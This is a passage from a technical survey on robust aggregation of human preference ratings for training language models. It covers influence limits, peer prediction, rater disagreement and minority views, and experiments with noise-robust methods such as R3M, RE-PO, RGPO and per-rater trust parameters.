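Capping weights limits how much influence raters can gain by manipulating their records. If no rater can have more than R times the weight of another, hostile raters must make up at least 1/(1 + R) of all raters to break a weighted median, regardless of their records. With R = 2, that is one third.

The cap also discards real information. For the earlier trio with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, R = 2 gives weights of 2, 1 and 1. If a coin decides ties, the vote is right about 85% of the time, compared with 90% under optimal weights and 79% under a majority vote. The cap also lets raters with terrible records keep some influence. And the liar with a measured accuracy of 90% needs only a modest advantage, which a loose cap does not remove.

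Time decay gives recent judgements more weight in the quality estimate than old ones. Suppose a rater with 190 right answers out of 200 starts lying on every question. Without decay, it takes 72 lies to bring their measured accuracy below 70%. If each new judgement reduces the weight of all earlier ones by 5%, it takes only six lies.

Decay effectively shortens a rater's record, which makes the estimate noisier. For an honest rater with an accuracy of 0.7, this rate of decay raises the standard error from 3.2 to 7.3 percentage points. Decay also lets raters who lied long ago regain a clean record. It mainly helps against a sudden change of behaviour, because a rater who spreads ten lies evenly among 190 careful judgements looks about 90% accurate throughout.

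### Influence that raters have to earn

The influence limiter, which Resnick and Sami introduced in 2007, bounds the net harm that any rater can do, whatever their strategy, without trying to identify liars. They summarise how it works in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*. The system predicts how a particular user, or a group that sees the same recommendations, will rate an item. Each rating from somebody else changes the prediction. When the user later rates the item, the system can check whether each change made the prediction better or worse.

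Every rater starts with a small credit of c/n. The credit rises when the rater's ratings reduce the error and falls when they increase it. Before accepting a new rating, the system shrinks its effect so that the worst possible damage is no greater than the rater's current credit. The credit can't fall below zero, so a rater's total damage, minus the good they have done, never exceeds c/n. An attacker with n false identities can therefore do net damage of at most c, regardless of the number of honest raters.

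Suppose the prediction that a user will like an item is 0.5, and a new rating would move it to 0.9. If the user then dislikes the item, the squared error rises from 0.25 to 0.81, so the possible damage is 0.56. A rater with a starting credit of 0.01 can move the prediction by only about 0.01. If the move is in the right direction, the credit nearly doubles. After seven such successes the credit is 0.63, and the eighth rating has its full effect. With a starting credit a hundred times smaller, it takes 14 successes instead of seven.

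Because credit grows exponentially, a much tighter limit reduces the effect of only a few more of an honest rater's ratings. Resnick and Sami prove that the information discarded from each honest rater is at most proportional to log(n/c). They also prove that no method with the same protection can avoid a loss of this order in the worst case, because an informed rater's first few ratings are too hard to distinguish from lucky guesses. A system that is safe against an attacker who can create unlimited identities would have to ignore every rater.

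Unlike the per-contributor cap of Allouah and colleagues, the limiter lets raters with a good record have a large effect on a single item, so a rater can still use up that record to attack one target. The bound also treats equal reductions in error as equally valuable, so improving a hundred trivial predictions can offset ruining an important one. It counts only the immediate effect of a rating, and an attacker might also mislead the system about later items. Most importantly, the limiter depends on someone supplying a later rating that settles whether a change was helpful.

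*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* applies the idea to a community whose members decide whether to interact with each other. Its protocol limits the damage from each malicious or incompetent user. Unlike a system that gives each rater a single quality estimate, it guarantees this for every group of honest users at once, so groups with incompatible tastes can coexist.

### A few trusted judgements against a hostile majority

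Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, show that an organiser can find good items even when most raters are hostile and coordinated. A share α of the raters is reliable, and the rest may do anything. The organiser wants to select the best share β of the items, and the method works as follows:

1. Assign items to raters at random and collect the ratings.
2. For each rater, estimate a complete list of that rater's top items, including items they never saw. Choose lists that fit the ratings while forcing many raters to share similar lists.
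3. Once all the ratings are in, have the organiser judge a small random sample of items.
4. Keep the share α of lists that best match the organiser's judgements, average them, and turn the average into one selection.

Reliable raters broadly agree on which items are best, so their lists form one large block. Hostile raters can form blocks too, but if a fraction α of raters is reliable, at most 1/α separate blocks can be that large. If 20% of raters are reliable, the organiser has to choose among at most five blocks, which takes few judgements however many raters and items there are.

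Without any trusted judgements, the task is impossible when fewer than half the raters are reliable. Hostile raters could imitate the reliable ones exactly, but with the items shuffled, and nothing in the ratings would distinguish the two groups. Dawid–Skene has the same ambiguity between a solution and its mirror image. The timing in step 3 also prevents raters from recognising gold questions, because the organiser hasn't yet chosen them when the raters answer.

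The theorem guarantees, with 99% probability, a selection whose average quality is within ε of the best possible on a scale from 0 to 1. When there are as many raters as items, the required numbers of judgements grow in proportion to

1/(βα³ε⁴) for each rater, and log(1/(αβε))/(βε²) for the organiser.

With α = 0.4, β = 0.5 and ε = 0.2, and ignoring the unknown constants, the bounds come to about 160 judgements for the organiser and nearly 20,000 for each rater. The number for raters is impractical, though Steinhardt and colleagues think that bound can probably be improved.

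Reliable raters must also make independent errors and roughly share the organiser's ranking, although some may be harsher than others. In preference feedback, a sincere group with different tastes therefore counts as unreliable. The organiser's sample then determines whose preferences prevail, as well as who is judged to be lying.

### Making honest reports pay

The defences above limit what a dishonest rater can achieve. An organiser can also design the quality estimate so that honest reports earn the highest score. This is fairly easy if the truth becomes known later. Suppose a rater believes that A is better with probability p and reports q. The expected squared error is

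p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

which is smallest when q = p. Hao and Duan use this to update each rater's weight after every round:

new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error)

Here α is a small step size. Expected weight falls linearly as expected squared error rises, so honesty also maximises expected weight. This is not true of Hedge, a common rule that multiplies the weight by e^(−η × error), where η is also a step size. The exponential makes the relationship nonlinear, and raters with strong beliefs gain by exaggerating them. Crude thresholds can do more harm. Suppose a rater gets a weight of 1 for a report within 0.2 of the outcome, 0.5 for one within 0.5, and 0 otherwise. A rater who believes the probability is 0.6 expects a weight of 0.3 from reporting it honestly and 0.6 from reporting 0.8.

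Under Hao and Duan's rule, the platform's excess error grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. In a simulation with five raters and 500 rounds, the most accurate rater ended with over 90% of the total weight. However, past performance can affect the weights for a long time. With 50 raters, 500 rounds and the recommended step size, a newcomer whose squared error is 0.1 lower may need up to 277 rounds to overtake a rater who starts with ten times the weight. An established rater who turns hostile, with a squared error 0.5 higher than an honest rater's, can keep more weight than the honest rater for up to 56 rounds if they start with ten times as much.

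Hao and Duan had traffic reports and radio channels in mind, where sensors or transmission records later reveal the truth. Most preference comparisons have no such check, so peer prediction uses another rater's report instead. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes the original method, which Miller and colleagues published in 2005. The method pays each rater according to how well their report predicts that of a randomly chosen peer. If all raters start from the same beliefs, each one does best by reporting honestly when the others do.

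If a rater expects 80% of peers to choose the longer answer, a reward for agreement encourages the rater to choose it too, even if they think it is worse. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) prove in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* that rewarding agreement can still work for rankings if the items are interchangeable before raters see them and each rater is more likely to perceive any two items in their true order than in reverse. For example, two independent raters who are each right 70% of the time agree on 58% of comparisons, but on only 42% if one of them reverses every answer. Visible features such as length can violate the first condition, and groups with different tastes may violate the second.

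Honesty may not be the only stable outcome. If all raters always pick the answer on the left, they agree 100% of the time but reveal nothing about which answer is better. Chen and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that raters can't coordinate on the items' labels. Shuffling the order of the answers helps make that true, but raters could still coordinate on length, for example by always picking the longer answer.

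The usual guarantees also concern a rater's expected score, as Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*. These guarantees may fail when raters care about something that isn't linear in the score, such as a bonus above a threshold. Log-odds weights and cut-offs have this problem because both turn scores into influence nonlinearly. For binary questions, Zhang and colleagues offer a mechanism under which honesty gives raters the best chance of exceeding any given score.

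*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which applies peer prediction to language models, calls the assumption that participants share starting beliefs the biggest barrier to practical use. Its second theorem instead assumes a large and diverse pool of participants. Even then, raters have to care about the reward. Someone who wants a particular answer to win may accept a lower score on a few targets. A group with many accounts can also use them as peers that agree with each other.

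## Studies of whether annotators who disagree are wrong

Robust estimators and agreement-based weights treat distance from other raters as a sign of error. That often works when a question has a right answer. *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups* (2019) found that similarity to other people's yes-or-no decisions reliably identified the more accurate people in breast and skin cancer diagnosis, geopolitical forecasting and general knowledge. Preference comparisons usually have no answer key, so researchers have to work out from the judgements themselves why raters disagree.

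### Why raters disagree about chatbot answers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual judgements behind two preference datasets. MultiPref has four raters for each pair of answers, and HelpSteer2 has three to five. Setting aside pairs with only ties or slight preferences, raters took opposite sides on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Three of the researchers then classified the causes in a sample of these pairs. A pair could have several causes, and the most common were:

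| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Even in the last row, the dissenting rater isn't necessarily at fault. Errors in a chatbot's answer are easy to miss, so the dissenter may be the only rater who noticed one. The classification is also a judgement, and the three researchers agreed only moderately with each other.

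A single disagreement is much harder to interpret than a large sample of them. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) studied posts that three raters had each labelled as hateful, offensive or neither. It acknowledges that a two-to-one split could mean that one rater draws the line elsewhere, or that one rater misread the post. Some disagreement also shrinks when raters score the same texts again. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), raters scored how subjective texts were, and their scores at first correlated only weakly. When two of them scored 250 texts again, the correlation between them was 0.68, higher than either rater's correlation with their own first scores.

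### Filters that remove the wrong people

If dissent were a good sign of carelessness, filters based on agreement would catch careless raters. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the only two of 22 datasets that kept known spammers' answers and had enough answers per question. In one, 19 of the 123 people who rated the safety of 350 items were spammers. In the other, 40 of the 207 crowd workers who answered an opinion survey were spammers. The original researchers had identified the spammers by other means, such as attention checks, although some of those labels may be wrong.

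Fleisig and colleagues used three common methods to rank the raters, then removed those with the lowest scores. One method was MACE, a relative of Dawid–Skene that estimates how often each rater answers without doing the task. The other two rely on agreement between raters. On the safety data, removing only 2% to 4% of raters, or at most about five people, gave the best results. On the survey data, no method classified raters more accurately than a rule that removed nobody. Removing more people eventually moved the average answers away from those of the genuine raters.

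Most spammers' answers varied about as much as everyone else's. The spammers who stood out tended to repeat the same answer, whereas the filters work best against random answers. On a divisive question, someone who always picks the most common answer agrees with others quite often, unlike a sincere dissenter.

*NUTMEG* used a simulation, in which the true views are known, to test how well aggregation methods recover a minority's views. It divided 150 raters into groups of 80% and 20%, gave the groups opposite views on some of the 500 items, and collected five labels per item. As the share of divisive items grew, majority voting, Dawid–Skene, MACE and two related methods became steadily worse at recovering the minority's views. NUTMEG's model estimates a separate right answer for each group. Its estimates of raters' competence correlated at 0.81 with their true competence, compared with 0.58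 for MACE. But the model must be given each rater's group, whereas Community Notes infers viewpoints from the ratings.

### Raters who contradict themselves

Raters can also contradict their own earlier judgements, which seems a better sign of a problem than disagreeing with other raters. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for such contradictions in PRISM, where people score chatbot answers, and in *PluriHarms* (2026), where 100 raters in the United States score how harmful prompts are from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues paired similar items that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms were inconsistent. The PRISM figure rose to 55% in a check that used a much wider pool of pairs.

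Some ratings are hard to defend. One person scored the same polite reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many such answers come from people who have no opinion or who form one on the spot.

Their most striking results use the inconsistency measure described earlier, which divides the variation in a rater's PluriHarms scores within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy, by the variation in random sets of the same rater's scores. Raters with below-median inconsistency gave harm scores 13.19 points higher on average than the others, and the correlation between inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65. Inconsistency therefore doesn't behave like random error, which would leave the two groups' averages about equal.

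But this ratio does not measure self-contradiction. Suppose one rater gives 90 to all six prompts about drugs and 30 to all six about finance. Their scores don't vary within a theme, so their ratio is 0. A second rater gives 90 to requests for help with a crime and 30 to requests for information, and each theme contains three of each kind. This rater applies a rule consistently, yet their ratio is about 1, the same as for random groupings. The 13-point gap may partly reflect a difference between people who judge by topic and people who judge by type of request.

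Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict, harmful or not, for 18.6% of prompts. In the underlying simulation, they repeatedly drew five raters per prompt. Compared with drawing from everyone, the verdict changed on 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half, and on 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. They don't give the number of prompts in this test, so the 18.6% could be 17 of about 91 prompts, or both counts combined, 28 of about 150. In the second case, filtering out the inconsistent raters would flip only about 11% of verdicts. They also report no comparison with removing a random half of the raters, which could flip some close verdicts by chance. They acknowledge that it is still an open question whether filtering or weighting by consistency improves a reward model.

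### A sincere minority of 30%

Suppose 100 careful raters score how much better a blunt answer is than a gentle one. Seventy give it +1, and thirty sincerely prefer the gentle answer and give −2. Suppose also that agreement-based weights are calculated from 100 earlier comparisons judged by the same people. The two groups wanted the same answer on 60 of these and opposite answers on 40, and everyone made mistakes 10% of the time. A majority-group rater therefore matches the consensus on 90 comparisons and a minority-group rater on only 58, the same as the honest rater in the earlier example of a coordinated group. Their log-odds weights are 2.20 and 0.32, respectively.

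| Rule | Result for the blunt answer |
|---|---|
| Mean | 0.1 |
| Median | 1.0 |
| Mean after dropping 20% at each end | 0.5 |
| Mean after dropping 30% at each end | 1.0 |
| Mean with agreement-based weights | 0.82 |

The mean shows a near tie because the minority feels more strongly. The median doesn't reflect that strength of feeling, and would be 1.0 whether the thirty raters gave −2 because blunt answers upset them or −10 because somebody paid them to. Trimming drops some or all of the minority's scores, depending on how much is trimmed. Agreement-based weights give the minority 6% of the influence, though they are 30% of the raters.

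If the same people vote instead, the blunt answer wins under every rule, but the rules give different training signals. A 70-to-30 vote gives a Bradley–Terry gap of 0.85, and the agreement-based weights raise it to 2.77, the gap that a 94% majority would give. Huang and colleagues want to give controversial comparisons less weight in training, but if their reliability estimates penalise the minority in this way, those comparisons will look more unanimous than they are.

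The median disregards the minority's strength of feeling only on the item being rated, whereas a low weight also reduces the minority's influence on other questions. Suppose that on a new question, 40 majority raters choose A and 30 choose B, while all 30 minority raters choose B. B wins by 60 votes to 40 under equal weights, but A wins with 54% of the total under agreement-based weights. If the groups had disagreed on more than half of the earlier comparisons, the minority's weights would be negative, and each minority vote for B would count for A.

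### Assistants, witnesses or representatives

Whether any of this is a fault depends on why the developer asked the raters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. Under the extension model, raters should answer as the designers would. Under the evidence model, their answers are evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Under the authority model, a representative group of raters has a right to decide, and its decision counts even if the designers disagree.

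Agreement-based weights are easy to justify under the extension model. Coyne's example is OpenAI's InstructGPT, whose researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. They used 75% agreement with themselves as a soft cut-off when selecting raters. If those researchers shared the majority's taste in the example above, a minority rater with 58% agreement would fall well below the cut-off. Rejecting that rater would be reasonable for a company choosing its product's tone, but misleading if the company described the result as the public's preference.

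Performance weighting works best for questions of fact, because some raters know more about medication doses than others. If the question is what a community finds offensive, Coyne recommends using a representative sample, not testing whether raters agree, and preserving the proportions in the result. The right result for the 100 raters would then be "70% prefer the blunt answer", which neither the median nor the weighted mean provides. A rater could still get a higher weight for predicting that percentage well, since the prediction has a right answer.

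Under the authority model, giving one person a weight of 0.32 and another 2.20 takes away most of the first person's vote because of how they voted before. Coyne treats majority rule, and so the median of votes, as a natural starting point. Majority rule is usually justified partly on the grounds that people who lose one vote can win another, and permanent weights undermine that. Coyne notes that both the authority model and the community version of the evidence model may justify adjusting for group membership, as some federated systems do for fairness.

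Coyne recommends separate procedures for different qualities of an answer instead of one overall judgement. A developer could then weight raters by expertise when they judge factual accuracy and equally when they judge answers on political controversies. This is sensible, but someone still has to decide how much each quality matters in the final reward.

### Using dissent to predict the population

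An unusual rater can be useful when the aim is to find out what a population thinks. In *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025) asked 39 crowd workers in Thailand 1,020 questions about social attitudes, with answers on an 11-point scale. They compared two methods of using the answers of up to 20 workers to predict the spread of answers among the other 19. The first, regularised averaging, moves the observed spread towards the average spread across all questions. The second trains a small neural network to predict the spread from each person's exact answer.

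With yes-or-no answers, the network needed about 17 people to match the average of 18. It needed about 10, or 44% fewer than averaging, when the researchers grouped the answers into five points, and 54% fewer on the full 11-point scale. Kagrecha and colleagues suggest that this is because when a habitually harsh rater gives only a mildly negative score, other people's scores are probably positive. A rule that discounts this rater for being far from the consensus loses that information.

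The saving was smaller with measures of error closer to those in RLHF. On the five-point scale, the network then needed 29% fewer people, for example 14 instead of 20. In the study's worked example with 10,000 questions, training the network takes 20 extra people on 1,000 of the questions. The total falls from 200,000 scores to 160,000, a saving of 20%. With fewer than about 3,300 questions, training the network would take more scores than it saves. The study did not test medians, trimmed means or Dawid–Skene, and did not train a reward model, so it supports using individual patterns of response but not performance weighting itself.

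*Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) found that models that predict each rater's answers separately were more accurate for raters who agreed with others, so better prediction doesn't guarantee that minority views count. Having more answers from a rater did not significantly improve accuracy.

### Weights from self-consistency and factual questions

Defenders of performance weighting can reply that weights don't have to depend on agreement with others. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) argues that self-consistency is especially useful for subjective tasks, because a rater can be consistent without sharing anyone else's opinion. In the example of 100 raters, this works. Everyone slips 10% of the time, so both groups repeat their own earlier choice with probability

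0.9² + 0.1² = 82%

and get the same weight. Factual gold questions would also treat the two groups equally, as long as they were equally well informed.

Real data give the reply some support. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored the similarity of AI answers on a five-point scale. They agreed only weakly with each other about similarity of meaning, but when raters repeated a score, it was always within one point of their first. This test is lenient, though, because two different raters' scores for meaning were also within one point of each other 82% of the time.

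A more serious difficulty is that self-consistency depends on the question as well as the person. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people repeat their comparisons after three days. When people had found one answer only slightly better, their consistency was so low that the study excluded those comparisons from its model tests. A careful rater who prefers A 60% of the time will repeat a choice only 52% of the time, barely more often than someone choosing at random. In Ghafouri and colleagues' statistical model of the PluriHarms data, differences between raters accounted for only about 11% of the variance in the inconsistency ratio, while differences between themes accounted for about half. A single weight per rater would therefore mostly reflect which questions that rater happened to receive.

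The estimates are also noisy. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per rater. With 20 repeats, the standard error of an 82% repeat rate is about 9 percentage points. If two equally reliable raters scored one standard error below and above that rate, their log-odds weights would be 1.7 and 3.0.

Self-consistency checks also can't detect a rater who is consistently biased or malicious. And if more consistent raters tend to hold stricter views on harm, as the correlation of −0.65 suggests, weighting raters by consistency gives those views more influence, even though the weights aren't based on comparing raters' opinions.

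Factual gold questions avoid some of these problems. Fleisig and colleagues recommend using clear test questions, along with data such as time spent, to find spammers. But knowing more facts doesn't entitle someone to more say in how blunt a chatbot should be. If one group scores lower because the questions are in its second language, weighting annotators by their scores would also reduce that group's say on matters of taste. A low pass mark does less damage because it removes people who aren't reading the questions and gives everyone else an equal vote.

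## Experiments in training language models on unreliable preference labels

In most of these experiments, researchers take a preference dataset, sometimes reverse a share of the labels, and train a small open language model on the result. Another AI model then compares the trained model's answers with those of a reference model, and the share of comparisons the trained model wins is its win rate. The usual baseline is DPO, which treats every label as correct. The methods below beat DPO in most tests, but the tests rarely show that they did so by finding the bad labels or raters.

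### Limiting the pull of one comparison

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, add a correction δ to each comparison in the Bradley–Terry model. Let m be the reward model's score for the answer the rater chose, minus its score for the other answer. Their method, R3M, assumes that

P(rater's choice) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(m + δ)))

A large δ explains a choice that the model would otherwise find very improbable. Training adds a penalty of λδ to the loss, which keeps most corrections at zero. For a given m, the best correction is

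δ = log(1/λ − 1) − m, or zero if that is negative.

Substituting this back into the loss gives an estimator closely related to Huber's. In ordinary training, the gradient of a comparison's loss with respect to the gap between the two scores has a magnitude of 1 minus the probability that the model assigns to the rater's choice. R3M caps this magnitude at λ. With λ = 0.3, a choice assigned a probability of 12% has a gradient magnitude of 0.3 instead of 0.88, while one assigned 88% still has a magnitude of 0.12. The cap doesn't remove leverage, so a false label on two very different answers can still distort the model considerably.

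The cap also distorts questions on which honest raters disagree. When 60 of 100 raters prefer A, ordinary training fits a gap of 0.41. R3M with λ = 0.5 raises it to 0.69, because the 40 votes for B hit the cap and the votes for A don't. The cap helps if hostile raters have reduced A's share from 60% to 54%, since R3M then gives 0.30, which is closer to the honest 0.41 than the 0.16 from ordinary training. Trimmed maximum likelihood has the same benefit and drawback.

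Bukharin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 7B with R3M and with DPO on two human preference datasets, one for dialogue and one for summarization, without adding any errors to the labels. Claude 3 Sonnet compared each model's responses with the starting model's on 800 prompts per task. R3M won 64.1% of the dialogue comparisons, against 59.9% for DPO, and 62.1% of the summarization comparisons, against 57.7%. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so neither lead is decisive by itself. R3M gave a non-zero correction to 1.2% of the dialogue labels and 10.8% of the summary labels. It stayed ahead of DPO after the researchers reversed a random 10% or 20% of the labels.

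In tests on three simulated robots, whose true reward is known, R3M also beat ordinary training in 26 of 27 combinations of robot and noise. The harshest noise reversed the comparisons with the largest true differences in reward. When it reversed a quarter of all labels, robots trained with R3M earned 16% to 26% of what they earned when trained on the true reward, compared with 8% to 21% for ordinary training. A modest share of bad labels can therefore ruin training if they are on the clearest comparisons.

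Bukharin and colleagues prove that the reward R3M learns is about as accurate as one learned from clean data, provided that few enough labels are wrong. But the theorem sets the penalty so high that the best value of the correction δ is zero for every comparison, which makes R3M equivalent to ordinary maximum likelihood. The proof therefore shows that ordinary training also tolerates a few bad labels, but it doesn't show that the correction helps.

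### Estimating the chance that a label is wrong

Another approach assumes that someone or something reverses a label with probability ε after the rater has chosen. If p is the probability that the model gives to the recorded choice, then

P(recorded choice) = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, estimate a separate ε for each comparison. They use logistic regression on features such as the length of the answers, how predictable the language model finds the text, and the gap between the two rewards. A comparison then pulls with a force of

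(1 − 2ε)p(1 − p) / ((1 − 2ε)p + ε)

With ε = 0.2, the force peaks at one third when p is one third and falls to 0.03 when p is 0.01, where ordinary training would give 0.99. R3M's force stays at its cap however badly a label fits, whereas this rule's force falls toward zero for very poor fits, as Tukey's biweight does with a distant score. If ε exceeds one half, the force changes sign and the model learns the opposite of the recorded choice.

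The table shows how often the trained models picked the better answer in clean test comparisons, after the researchers reversed 40% of the training labels. UltraFeedback and HH_Golden are preference datasets, and ROPO is a competing method that can discard suspicious comparisons but not reverse them.

| Model and data | DPO | ROPO | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback | 51.9% | 54.1% | 70.8% |
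| Pythia-1B, HH_Golden | 58.6% | 62.0% | 98.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | 65.0% | 66.6% | 78.9% |
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 62.1% | 64.4% | 78.5% |

These are very large gains, but the test suits the method. Xu and colleagues simulated errors with a logistic model of the same kind of features, reversing every label whose predicted flip probability was above 0.8. The errors were therefore largely predictable from the text. The researchers made the task harder by giving their method only the lengths. Even so, if a hostile rater lied about one political topic, the false labels might not correlate with any of these features.

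The win rates in this experiment, which were judged by an AI, were erratic. On UltraFeedback, Pythia-1B trained with DPO won 67.0% of comparisons against its starting model with clean labels, 56.4% with 20% of labels reversed, and 64.4% with 40% reversed, even though its accuracy at 40% was almost down to chance. An AI judge's verdicts can therefore be a poor measure of whether a model has learned the raters' preferences.

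Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, use the same formula but tie the error rate to the rater. If η is a rater's estimated reliability, the probability that one of their labels is correct is

w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

Training then treats the label as correct with probability w and as reversed with probability 1 − w. After each batch, the rater's estimated reliability, η, moves part of the way towards the average w of that rater's labels. For a rater with η = 0.9, a label that the model considers 90% probable gets a w of 0.99, one at 10% gets 0.5, and one at 2% gets 0.16. The method is close to Dawid–Skene, but the language model replaces the other raters, so it works even when only one person has judged each comparison. For the same reason, a badly mistaken model can lower the estimated reliability of raters who are right.

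The main experiments used data derived from UltraFeedback that didn't identify raters, so Cao and colleagues treated all the labels as the work of one virtual rater. Such a model can't separate accurate raters from careless ones. If half the labels come from a rater with a reliability of 0.9 and half from one with a reliability of 0.5, the model assigns all of them a reliability of 0.7.

The experiments used AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares a model's answers with reference answers and a correction removes the advantage of longer answers. The win rate rose from 28.5% under DPO to 35.5% with Mistral-7B, and from 40.8% to 44.1% with Llama-3-8B. Hölder-DPO, a robust loss that cancels the influence of extreme outliers, reached 30.1% with Mistral-7B and 39.3% with Llama-3-8B.

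The larger gain depends heavily on the initial reliability setting. A value of 0.9 gave the 35.5%, while 0.99, 0.75 and 0.55 gave between 30.9% and 31.4%, which cuts the lead over DPO from seven points to fewer than three. The researchers compared these values on the same benchmark they used for the main result, so part of the seven-point lead may come from a lucky choice of value.

### Weighting known raters

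The MultiPref dataset identifies its 227 raters, so Cao and colleagues could estimate each one's reliability separately. Their method again beat DPO, by 31.8% to 28.8% with Mistral-7B and by 41.1% to 36.7% with Llama-3-8B. The gain was larger for Llama and smaller for Mistral than in the runs that used a single virtual rater. Because the datasets differ, this comparison can't isolate the value of knowing who the raters are, but it doesn't suggest a large one.

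Huang and colleagues presented a fuller form of rater weighting at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. Their method, RGPO, runs Dawid–Skene on the votes before training. It uses the results to pick the preferred answer in each pair and to give each rater j a reliability q_j, the average of the rater's estimated accuracies when the true answer is A, B or a tie. It then scales each comparison's DPO loss as follows:

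1. Leave out raters who voted for a tie, and find the share P of the remaining reliability that supports A.
2. Compute the agreement s = 1 + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂(1 − P), which is 0 for an even split and 1 for a unanimous vote.
3. Multiply the loss by ½(tanh(s/λ) + 1), where λ sets how sharply the weight rises with agreement.

With λ = 1, a unanimous comparison gets a weight of 0.88, and a three-to-two split between equally reliable raters gets 0.51. If the three raters in the majority have a reliability of 0.8 and the two in the minority have 0.5, the weight rises only to 0.56. Rater quality therefore matters mainly in the earlier step, where it determines which answer counts as preferred.

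In ablations with Llama-3-8B on MultiPref, removing the Dawid–Skene step eliminated most of RGPO's gain over DPO trained on an equal-weight vote. DPO had a length-corrected win rate of 35.6%, and RGPO had 38.3%. RGPO's rate fell to 37.5% without the loss scaling and to 35.8% without the Dawid–Skene step. Some other results were less favourable to RGPO. With Qwen2.5-7B, its win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, was 77.1%, compared with 78.2% for DPO.

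It isn't clear that RGPO gained by recognising good raters. Dawid–Skene classified 29% of the MultiPref comparisons as ties, compared with 12% under an equal vote. RGPO leaves ties out of training, so it trained on about 7,400 comparisons, while the baseline had about 9,200. Part of the gain may come from dropping disputed pairs, which an organiser could do using the vote margin. Huang and colleagues tested a related filter that removed the comparisons raters felt least confident about. It reached 36.1%, but it didn't remove the pairs on which raters disagreed most.

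The results on HelpSteer2 give stronger grounds for the same doubt. This dataset doesn't identify raters, so Huang and colleagues used each judgement's position in the list as a substitute for the rater's identity. Their method improved DPO by 3.0 points there, slightly more than the 2.8 points on MultiPref, which has real rater identities. The six positions did have different scoring patterns, so they may carry some information about quality, but a position doesn't track one rater's record across judgements.

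On MultiPref, the lowest reliability scores belonged mainly to people who had judged very few comparisons. Shrinkage would reduce this problem. The experiments included no known bad raters, so they can't show whether the method would have identified one.

### Reversing the votes of a rater who is always wrong

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, put bad raters into the experiment deliberately. They give each rater k a trust parameter αₖ inside the Bradley–Terry formula:

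P(rater k prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−αₖ(R_A − R_B)))

where R_A and R_B are the rewards of the two options. If A's reward is higher by 1, a rater with α = 1 prefers A 73% of the time, one with α = 0 chooses at random, and one with α = −1 prefers A only 27% of the time. Training adjusts the rewards and the trust parameters together. When α is negative, the learning signal changes sign, so a vote for B counts as evidence for A. In practice the method keeps trust between −1 and 1 and rescales it so that at least one rater has full influence.

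The experiments used simulated raters and robot control tasks. Three of the four raters chose correctly, and the fourth always chose the worse option. Each rater judged different comparisons, so the method couldn't measure agreement directly and relied on the shared reward model to connect their judgements. It assigned negative trust to the fourth rater. On two tasks in which a robot arm handles objects, it performed nearly as well as training with the true reward, while a standard method that weights all raters equally failed or fell far behind. On a harder running task, it fell short of the performance achieved with the true reward.

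Hosseini and colleagues also tested two robust methods that ignore who gave each label, using the same tasks and mixtures of raters. RIME filters out comparisons that contradict the current reward model, and sometimes reverses their labels. MCP dilutes bad labels by blending comparisons. When the fourth rater was hostile, both methods did worse than the trust parameters on all three tasks. When that rater chose at random instead, the trust parameters' advantage shrank. On one of the robot-arm tasks, RIME did about as well as they did for much of the training, and on the running task the trust parameters did about as well as the other methods.

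Another experiment with a walking robot varied both the mixture of five raters and the number of comparisons. The table gives the final reward.

| Raters | 500 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five reliable | 891 | 924 | 938 | 943 |
| Three reliable, two hostile | 65 | 112 | 945 | 954 |
| Two reliable, two random, one hostile | 197 | 197 | 829 | 66 |
| Two reliable, three hostile | 36 | 28 | 17 | 14 |

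The method recovered completely with three reliable raters and two hostile ones once it had 5,000 comparisons. It never recovered when most raters were hostile, because it has the same mirror-image ambiguity as Dawid–Skene. The collapse from 829 to 66 is more worrying, since it happened with two reliable raters and only one hostile one. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that early mistakes in the reward may steer the robot towards unhelpful experience, making later feedback less useful.

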